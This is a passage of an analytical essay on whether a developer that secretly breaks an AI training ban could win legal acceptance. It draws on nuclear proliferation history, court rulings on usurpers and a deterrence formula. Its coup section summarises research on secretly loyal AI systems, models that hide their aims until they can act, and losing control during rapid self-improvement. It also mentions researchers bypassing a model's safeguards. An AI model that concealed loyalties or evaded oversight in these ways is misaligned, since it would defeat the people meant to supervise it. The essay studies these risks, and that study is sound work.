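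On that account, a fait accompli works best when the loser can tolerate the loss. A state that announced a decisive strategic advantage would be telling its rivals that they could lose everything, so the seizure of an empty island is a poor comparison. The state would do better to describe its breakthrough as modest, though its rivals might not believe it.

### The bomb

Nuclear weapons are the closest technological comparison, because a state can build them at home and in secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most of its members to acquire them but exempts any state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The exemption covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which first tested only in October 1964. These five had broken no such treaty, since none existed when they first tested, but the Non-Proliferation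 Treaty later gave them a legal privilege because they had succeeded early.

Four other states have since acquired nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them.

| State | Position under the treaty | First test | Main sanctions | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | 1974 | American, 1998–2001; limits on nuclear trade until 2008 | The war in Afghanistan; American interest in India as a partner |
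| Pakistan | Never joined | 1998 | American, 1979–81 and, in various forms, 1990–2001 | Two wars in Afghanistan |
| Israel | Never joined | None acknowledged | None over its weapons | |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 2006 | UN, since 2006 | Not lifted |

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they could not break it. But India was accused of misusing nuclear imports, because the plutonium for its 1974 test came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India replied that the test was a peaceful explosion of the kind that might be used for mining. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop others from doing what India had done. From 1992, the group's rules barred most nuclear sales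 to any country that did not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, except the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty.

India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. American law required the President to cut off most aid and oppose many international loans. The Security Council condemned both countries and said that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Within about two months, Congress exempted farm exports because American growers wanted to sell wheat to Pakistan. President Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on 22 September 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

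The United States then also asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's first test, to exempt India from its inspection rule. The group agreed in September 2008. India promised to continue its pause in testing and to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, but it kept the other eight for its own purposes. The group had accepted the result 34 years after the first test, but it did not say that India had been right to explode the device. India still lacks the legal status of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

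American policy towards Pakistan followed American needs even more closely. The United States cut off aid over Pakistan's nuclear programme in April 1979, and restored it in 1981 because Pakistan was supporting the resistance to the Soviet army in Afghanistan. For several years American presidents certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify this, and most aid stopped again. Pakistan later asked for an exemption like India's and did not get one. The two countries had the same position under the treaty, so the law cannot explain the difference. Pakistan was a smaller market and less useful against China, and its leading nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

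Other governments have never had to decide formally whether to accept an Israeli nuclear weapon, because Israel has never announced that it has one. When Norway supplied heavy water for its reactor, Israel promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. American officials pressed Israel for years about what it was building. Declassified documents suggest that President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding in 1969 that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one, and that the United States would stop pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

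North Korea is the only one of the four that accepted the rule and then broke it. International inspectors found in 1993 that it was violating its obligations. It gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said it needed only one more day, although the treaty requires three months. The other members have never agreed on whether it actually left. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions, which it later extended to most of the country's exports. North Korea carried out five more tests despite the sanctions. Russia, which had voted for the sanctions, began buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions, and that June it signed a defence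 treaty with North Korea.

The four cases cannot establish that other states forgive those who stay outside a treaty and punish those who cheat on it. North Korea was already an enemy of the United States, and it had little that rich countries wanted to buy. If India had joined the treaty and cheated, Washington might still have wanted its help against China in 2008.

The table also lists only states that got the bomb. Iraq and Libya joined the treaty, tried to build weapons in secret and failed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A government deciding whether to start a forbidden AI project should count those cases too.

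### If a state broke an AI agreement and won

A government that joined the coalition Scher and colleagues propose, then trained a model far above the limit and gained a large lead, would have broken a rule it had accepted, as North Korea did. A government that had never signed would be closer to India's position, and could say that its rivals were trying to bind it to their own agreement.

The formal duty of non-recognition would probably not apply in either case. A limit on training runs is an ordinary treaty rule, not a peremptory norm, and having a trained model involves no claim to a legal status that other states could deny. That would change if the winner used the model to annex territory or claimed an exclusive right to decide who else might build one. Under the law of treaties, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may also suspend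 the treaty for itself. This remedy suits arms control, where no state wants to stay bound while a rival advances, but it would free every member to start the training runs that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Some governments would soon make deals with the winner if it had something they needed. A country short of doctors might want the model's medical advice, and one under attack might want its help with cyber defence. They could buy both without declaring the breach lawful, as buyers of Rhodesian chrome did. Rivals with less to gain would be more likely to keep up sanctions and exclude the winner from their agreements. The winner would gain most from a new treaty with a cut-off date just after its own breakthrough, like the one that protects the five nuclear powers, but it would need the states it had cheated to sign.

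The rule-breaker's position could therefore stay unsettled for decades while its trade slowly recovered. But India could wait for acceptance because other governments could live with an Indian bomb, and some would not be willing to live with a superintelligent AI. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that such a system would kill everyone, including its makers. They think a state that understood this would not defect, and that other states might have to use force against one that failed to understand it. They concede that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Its neighbours would face the same 5% risk without the prospect of power, so they would have far less reason to wait and see whether they could live with the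 result.

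## Would an AI breakthrough give its owner the control that courts have recognised?

The usurpers whom judges accepted already ran a country. The directors of the secret AI project could use "winning" to mean anything from owning a very useful product to ruling the state. Their legal position would depend on how much control over the state they had gained.

| What the owner has | What the state can still do | Likely outcome |
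|---|---|---|
| A model so valuable that the state wants to keep it | Switch it off, take it over, punish the people who made it | The state keeps the model on its own terms and can bargain over the penalty |
| A model that nobody can reliably destroy | Punish its makers and control the computers that run it | The state has to live with the model, but the offence stands |
| Power over the state itself | Nothing, for as long as the imbalance lasts | Incapacity, and perhaps approval from judges who depend on the winner |

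An AI breakthrough would resemble a usurpation only if it gave its owner power over the state. A company with a valuable or indestructible model is still subject to the government whose rule it broke, however rich the company becomes.

### A model the state wants to keep

Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 show which side has more leverage over a valuable model. Neither concerned a ban on training, so they provide little evidence of how officials would treat a lawbreaker.

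On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it disagreed, but took both models offline to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

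Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to list its shares. Despite that valuation, the listing gave the government more leverage over the company, because investors would worry that officials might switch the models off again.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also increases refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing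 power.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day, 19 days after the order.

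Officials never tried to destroy the models, and they restored Mythos 5 first to the organisations they had approved. The government obtained its concessions by letter, without a trial. Anthropic's value may have helped bring the models back quickly, but it did not let the company ignore the order.

The other dispute had begun in February, over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which had given the company a $200 million contract in July 2025, wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which let it remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors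 from using Claude in defence work.

The Pentagon had used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

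Katsas had identified a real source of power, because a state that builds a model into its work depends on whoever can alter that model. In this case the Pentagon responded by ending the dependence. It had not got Anthropic to accept its terms, but Anthropic could not make it keep buying and had to ask judges for help.

Anthropic also worked in the open, so officials could reach it with a letter. They could not write to a secret project until they found it, but the company running it would need staff, chips and bank accounts just as Anthropic did.

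### A model nobody can take back

Governments may find it easier to close a company than to get rid of the models it has trained. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes the development of a "catastrophically dangerous" model as almost impossible to reverse. The term covers models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build a system that could, or be modified to do either.

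An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a computer can copy like any other file. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. During training, developers run the model on many machines at once and save versions along the way, which leaves many copies. Even a developer that deleted every copy would struggle to prove it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

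A model is also far easier to run than to train. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run afterwards. A government that wants to prevent training can concentrate on large data centres, but once the model exists, the government has to watch every small cluster that could run it.

In the toll bridge example, the authorities could knock the bridge down and everyone could see it was gone, but they could never be as sure that a model was gone. They could still prosecute the people who trained it, just as they could charge the bridge's builder while traffic continued to cross.

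Barnett is mainly concerned with proving deletion to rival states, which would assume that a copy remained. A domestic court could accept weaker proof, because it could order the directors to delete the model and jail them if a copy turned up.

Easy copying also threatens the advantage the directors are counting on. They may be able to hide a copy from the police, but an employee or a spy could take another to a competitor. The model would then be permanent, but the company would no longer have exclusive possession of it.

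### How large a lead, and how quickly?

The directors would need much more than possession to hold power over the state. They are counting on a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents in most respects but not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome that threat too, and would have its rivals at its mercy.

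The case for such an advantage starts with the dominance doctrine, which holds that AI research will speed up once AI systems do most of it. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". They suggest that if only one country had it, that country might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) estimate how much labour a leading company might command, based on the largest company having enough chips by 2030 for about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between one million (10^23 / 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 / 10^13) of them at once.

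Even numbers this large do not show that one company would dominate another, because a competitor with an equally good model and half the chips could run half as many copies. A decisive advantage would have to come from a better model, so the argument depends on how much better the model must be and how long it stays ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate rivals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They imagine AI systems advancing through numbered levels of capability, where someone with a level 30 system might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

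A leader who needs a long lead has to stop rivals from catching up. But rivals can train their own models on the answers the leader's model gives, and states can steal its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means a company can withstand the most determined state attackers. They also mention diminishing returns to computing power and data, which would make each further advance at the front harder than copying the last one.

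They concede that self-improving AI could change this. If each system found more efficient ways to train its successor, the leader might pull away faster than anyone could copy it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid leap, because rivals would match or obstruct gradual progress. But it also argues that a developer is most likely to lose control of its system during such a leap. If that happened, the directors would have built a decisive system without gaining the advantage themselves.

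Secrecy could protect the project from copying and sabotage, but it also limits the project's size. Katzke and Futerman think that even a state probably could not hide a superintelligence programme, given the scale required. The directors have a few dozen employees and have to disguise every large purchase of computing power, while their competitors can hire and buy openly.

### Turning a lead into power

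Even if the company got far ahead, its lead would be in software, and it would have to turn that lead into power over people, territory and weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who see the history of earlier general-purpose technologies as a reason to doubt that AI will quickly produce military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and even brilliant designs still have to be manufactured.

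Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that to have a decisive advantage, the leader must keep the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would take several difficult technical achievements at once. If a rival had 300 warheads and the leader stopped 99% of them, three would still get through. Patell and Guest conclude that it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible.

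Rivals may also act before the leader is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues make bold claims about superintelligence, but they advise states not to seek sole control of it. They expect other governments to sabotage such a project, covertly at first and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deterrent would work only for a time. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make dangerous progress without huge data centres. Good cyber defences might also leave missile strikes as the only effective form of sabotage, which would make a crisis more dangerous. These are good reasons to doubt that sabotage could hold AI back for decades, but a single well-timed attack could stop the directors.

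Patell and Guest argue that fear of a decisive advantage could provoke a rival to attack preventively even if the advantage were technically impossible. Private ownership of the project would not help its directors. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts viewed Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory whose program beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

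The doubts about speed may weaken as AI systems take over more AI research, which Barnett says companies are racing to automate. The doubts about converting a lead into power are less likely to weaken, because they concern factories, nuclear arsenals and what frightened governments would do, all of which a company would still face after solving the research problem.

### What would a court look for?

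Taking over one country might require much less than a strategic monopoly. When Uganda's judges considered Milton Obote's 1966 takeover, they asked whether he governed Uganda. They did not require a decisive advantage over any foreign power, and he had none. An AI company could be far stronger than Obote was and still fall short of governing a country.

Most usurpers took over a working administration. In Pakistan, Uganda and Rhodesia they already held high office, so tax officials and police officers kept taking instructions from people they knew. A company has no magistrates or tax collectors, so it would have to win over the existing ones or replace them.

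The AI's owner would also need obedience, which is more than having many customers. A judge would ask whether people complied with orders they would rather have ignored, such as a new tax or a curfew.

The old government might survive as a rival, as Mahendra Chaudhry's did in Fiji. Ministers who escaped abroad could likewise remain rivals to a company, especially if other states still recognised them.

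Some courts also require popular acceptance, and AI could make the evidence for it less reliable. If AI systems ran the ministries, a judge could not infer from their smooth running what people thought of their rulers. Barnett expects AI companies to use AI-generated persuasion against regulation, and a regime could use it before a referendum. A free election with outside observers would still be some evidence of acceptance, as it was in Fiji in 2025, but the regime would have to risk losing it.

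A regime backed by AI might meet the requirement that its control last more easily than the other requirements. Davidson and colleagues think its leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. Patell and Guest acknowledge that an advantage might be temporary if rivals catch up or gain some other strength. Rhodesia's judges could not tell in their regime's first month whether it would be permanent, and nobody could tell that about an AI-backed regime so early either.

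A president with exclusive use of the model would come much closer than the directors to meeting these requirements, because he would already control the ministries and the army and have a claim to office. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, alongside military officials and the leaders of AI projects. If the directors built a model powerful enough to overturn the constitution, a politician who took it from them might be best placed to use it.

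### Who has to believe in the winner?

Usurpers have needed helpers, who want to know which side will win. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a military coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another and to finish on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. If enough of them believe the coup will succeed, they support it, and their support makes it succeed.

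The belief can also collapse. In February 1981 Spanish officers took the parliament hostage, and some commanders elsewhere hesitated. King Juan Carlos appeared on television that night to reject the coup. The coup failed to spread, and the hostage-takers surrendered the next day.

A favourable court ruling could strengthen such expectations by signalling to civil servants, banks and foreign governments that the new rulers were likely to stay. It also gave cautious people a respectable reason to cooperate.

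Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could reduce this dependence on other people. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and many other workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all of that work, strikes and disobedience would constrain that ruler much less. The ruler could later replace even the supporters who had helped him gain power.

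They see two related dangers. AI systems might appear to serve the public while secretly being loyal to someone else. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their aims until they can act on them. A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable systems for themselves, which would give them an advantage in planning and persuasion over everyone meant to supervise them.

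All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published their analysis. Loyal or secretly loyal systems would give someone control of a state only if governments and armies had put those systems in important positions. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If governments did this, anyone trying to seize power would again have to persuade others to join in.

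People would also have to install the systems that made them unnecessary. During that period, engineers and generals could refuse to help, and they would have an unusually strong reason to refuse, since the ruler might soon have no use for them. They might still cooperate if they believed everyone else would. The ruler's control would then again depend on what people expected each other to do, at the stage when the project was most vulnerable.

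A ruler who got past that point might have no use for a court. Earlier usurpers wanted a judge's approval because it helped to win over people whose cooperation they needed. If machines carried out the ruler's orders, a court's judgment would have little effect on his power. He might still want approval to reassure trading partners, or out of vanity. But the seven usurpers whom local courts validated all governed through people, so their success in court is poor evidence of how judges would treat a ruler who did not need to.

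The directors would need legal acceptance most while they still depended on employees, suppliers and officials, when a prosecutor could still have them arrested.

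## How does the hope of acceptance change a developer's calculation?

The directors must decide whether to start their project before they know if it will work, and long before any court or government decides how to respond. They concluded that the prohibition gave them no good reason to hold back. Whether they are right depends on how a possible gain compares with several possible losses. Writing that comparison as simple algebra shows which of their assumptions matter most.

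### Crime as a gamble

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose, not in their motives.

A driver who skips a £10 parking charge, for example, risks a £50 fine. If wardens catch one cheat in ten, the fine costs him £5 on average, so cheating saves him money. If they catch one in four, it costs him £12.50 on average, so paying the charge is cheaper. The council could get the same result without hiring more wardens by raising the fine to £125.

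Becker pointed out that catching more people requires police, judges and juries, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives what the offender pays. If offenders cared only about the average result, a government could save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormously. Prison costs society more than a fine because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings, and the prisoner loses his earnings and freedom.

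If the directors succeed, everyone will notice their offence. They can't rely on going unnoticed, as a parking cheat does, so they hope that nobody will punish them. They therefore have to calculate the risk of punishment after success separately from the risk after failure.

### Adding acceptance

Six quantities are enough for a simple version:

- *p* is the directors' own estimate of their chance of success.
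- *V* is what they gain if they succeed.
- *C* is what they would get by complying.
- *F* is the penalty.
- *d* is the chance that the state punishes them if they fail.
- *r* is the chance of ratification if they succeed.

Breaking the rule pays if

pV − p(1 − r)F − (1 − p)dF > C

The first term is the expected gain, the second is the expected penalty after a success that nobody ratifies, and the third is the expected penalty after a failure.

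Here *r* covers anything that spares the winners the penalty, including a retroactive statute, a pardon or the state's inability to punish them. It does not cover a court that lets the model keep running while prosecutors charge the directors. The formula also assumes that the state always punishes winners who get no ratification, that those winners still keep the gain, and that the directors care only about average outcomes.

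Setting the two sides equal gives the penalty at which breaking the rule stops paying:

F = (pV − C) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d)

If ratification is impossible, *r* is 0 and the penalty must reach (pV − C) / (p + (1 − p)d). If ratification is certain, *r* is 1 and the penalty must reach (pV − C) / ((1 − p)d). Dividing the second by the first shows that certain ratification multiplies the required penalty by

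1 + p / ((1 − p)d)

The multiplier depends on how the chance of winning compares with the chance of failing and then being penalized. It does not contain *V* or *C*, so it is the same for a small prize as for a large one.

Suppose success brings a gain of 1,000 (in, say, millions of dollars), complying brings 20, and the state punishes half of those who break the law and fail. A doubtful developer who sees one chance in ten of success expects to gain 100 from breaking the law, 80 more than from complying. Without ratification, he would be punished whenever he succeeded and half the times he failed, a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the penalty must be at least 80 / 0.55, or about 145, to deter him. If ratification is certain to follow success, he is punished only after failure, with probability 0.45, and the penalty must be at least 80 / 0.45, or about 178.

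A confident developer who puts his chance of a breakthrough at 0.6 expects to gain 580 more by breaking the law than by complying. To offset that gain, the penalty must be 725 without ratification (580 / 0.8) and 2,900 with it (580 / 0.2).

| Developer's estimate of success | Penalty needed, no ratification | Penalty needed, even chance of ratification | Penalty needed, certain ratification | Multiplier |
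|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 145 | 160 | 178 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 431 | 560 | 800 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 725 | 1,160 | 2,900 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 926 | 1,760 | 17,600 | 19 |

The hope of acceptance hardly affects a developer who expects to fail and worries about what happens then. A confident developer, however, has little reason to fear a penalty that applies only to failures, because he does not expect to fail.

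A small doubt about acceptance makes a developer much easier to deter. At *p* = 0.6, deterring a developer who is 90% sure of acceptance takes a penalty of about 2,230, nearly a quarter less than for one who is certain. General Chun could not have been certain in 1979, and the directors have less precedent to go on than he had.

But punishment after success may also come late. Chun went on trial 16 years after his coup. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a fine due in 16 years costs about 46% as much as the same fine today. If the confident developer expected that delay, the penalty needed without ratification would rise from 725 to about 1,220.

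### What a company cannot pay

A government could try to deal with a high multiplier by setting a very high fine, but a company can't pay more than it owns.

*The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986), analyses people who cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court orders him to pay $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger order deters him no more than the smaller one. In the paper's corporate example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company would count only the $100 million it could lose. It might therefore build a plant that was not worth the risk to everyone else, and spend too little on safety.

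The same limit applies to a penalty for breaking a rule. Suppose the confident developer's company has assets of 500, which it would still have after a failure, and that success would raise them to 1,500. If ratification is certain, the state can punish only failure. Even if the state takes all 500, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 × 500 = 100, far below the 580 needed, so no fine would deter this company.

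Without ratification, the state could also fine the company after a success, when it would be much richer. A fine of 800 would then be enough, because the expected penalty would be 0.6 × 800 for success plus 100 for failure, or 580. Ratification is therefore more damaging than it appears from the table, because it removes the penalty in the case where the company could afford to pay it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the limit on what a firm can pay matters for large firms only when the sums are very large. Today's AI fines are far below that limit, since California's maximum is $1 million per violation and OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A court could not collect all of that value in cash, because a fine that large would make the shares fall, but it could collect a great deal.

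But the prize might be even larger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* discusses a projection, based on assumptions by the economist Anton Korinek, that would value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Mowshowitz says that nobody could base a valuation on that figure, but a director might still have something like it in mind. With the same even chance of punishment after failure, certain ratification and a small *C*, it would take a penalty of about $7 trillion to deter a developer with only a one-in-ten chance of success. That is roughly eight times what OpenAI was worth, so on these numbers fines could not deter a doubtful developer either.

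### If nobody is left to sue

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. No one could sue after human extinction, and a lesser disaster might leave the courts working but bankrupt the company responsible, with damages beyond what any plausible insurance policy would cover.

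In the formula, such a catastrophe is a failure after which the state collects nothing. If half of the confident developer's failures were of this kind, the chance of punishment after failure would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the penalty needed when ratification is certain would double from 2,900 to 5,800.

A director who took this possibility seriously would weigh the risk of his own death, and might need no legal penalty to deter him. But Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It gave this warning while preparing to sell them shares, so believing in the danger evidently does not make a company stop. Its leaders may think somebody else would build the technology less carefully.

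Weil's remedy is to make companies pay before a catastrophe happens. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that victims can sue over, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the same conduct might have caused. Suppose a fault in a model causes $10 million of damage, and experts think each such accident carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add about $100 million in punitive damages.

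This would require new legislation or a large change of direction by judges. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that no one has seen. Weil accepts that the scheme would deter little if companies expected few small accidents before a large one. That limitation is serious here because a project that stays inside one building until it succeeds may injure nobody who could bring the first lawsuit.

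### If money stops mattering

OpenAI's own documents suggest that a fine might also fail to worry a winner because money could matter less after a breakthrough. OpenAI, which once limited investors' profits, told them in the operating agreement for its business arm to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world" (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*).

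If that is right, the directors would lose little they cared about by paying a fine after a breakthrough, and the second term in the formula would shrink towards zero, as it would if ratification were certain. Even if the state refused every pardon and collected every fine, deterring the confident developer would still take a penalty of 2,900, because only a fine after failure would hurt him. Prison would not lose its deterrent effect in the same way.

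The warning is weak evidence about what companies expect, because a lawyer may have put it there mainly to protect OpenAI from disappointed investors. When OpenAI created the structure in 2019, it also wrote that success would bring "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, which suggests that it expected people to keep counting and dividing value. OpenAI has since removed the limits on profit, and shareholders now own ordinary equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. People who expected money to become worthless soon would have little reason to negotiate over that change.

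Some directors may want the breakthrough for reasons other than money, such as fame, power or the belief that they would use the technology better than a rival. A court could not confiscate that kind of gain, so a fine would have to be larger to outweigh it.

### Where does the developer's estimate come from?

The table shows how much depends on *p*, which is only the directors' opinion. Suppose their real chance is 0.1. A legislature that knows this and expects ratification sets the penalty at 180, slightly more than is needed to deter them. But the directors think their chance is 0.6. They expect a gain of 600 and a penalty of 0.4 × 0.5 × 180 = 36, which leaves them with 564, against the 20 they would get by complying. The penalty would deter directors who knew their real chance, but it does not deter these.

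Founders tend to be optimistic. When Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new American business owners for a 1988 article, 81% put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third put it at ten in ten. They were less hopeful about other businesses like their own. Most were opening ordinary firms, not planning a crime, so the figures aren't direct evidence about AI developers. But these owners had chosen to take a risk, and the directors would have too.

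The problem is worse when several companies could break the same rule. If ten of them estimate their chances and each makes some honest error, the one that most overestimates its chances will probably be the one that goes ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues have called a related problem the unilateralist's curse. To work, a ban therefore needs a penalty that deters the most optimistic developer, not just the average one.

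To succeed, the directors must also finish before anyone stops them, keep control of the model, and find that their lead is decisive. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is only 51%. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how likely such a series is to succeed, because each step looks probable.

Foreign governments could add another step by sabotaging the project, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely China is to try this if the United States sets out to build superintelligence alone. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if it did not act, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied, these give about a 25% chance that Chinese threats or attacks would delay American development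 by at least six months. These are one researcher's guesses, but a director who never considers the risk is in effect assuming it is zero.

Compulsory insurance could bring in a second opinion. Weil wants developers to carry cover that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, so that an insurer would have to agree before training began. He was still presenting this alongside his other proposals in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The law would have to require the insurance, because a company gains little by insuring against losses it could never pay. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that his victims would otherwise have borne. Insurance could restrain an optimistic developer who worked openly, but the directors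 of a secret project would be unlikely to tell an insurer about it.

### Does certainty deter more than severity?

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment after failure has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US National Institute of Justice, concludes that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Long sentences add little, partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025), the psychologist Tom Tyler also reports that people respond most to how likely they think punishment is. He adds that researchers consider deterrence an expensive way to get small improvements in compliance, and that cheaper approaches work as well or better.

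Becker had noticed this pattern. His model implies, oddly, that offenders like risk if they respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the sentence. That may be true of people who would stake their freedom on a 10% chance of an enormous prize. For many street offenders, a simpler explanation may be that they act quickly and think little about a sentence years away.

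Unlike street offenders, the directors have lawyers who can tell them the maximum sentence, and months to think about it. Evidence about companies is thinner, but it points in a similar direction. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. Punitive sanctions on their own had no significant effect. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of several measures worked more consistently, on individuals as well as companies. The criminologist John Braithwaite (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) welcomed the review but noted limits in the studies behind most of its tests.

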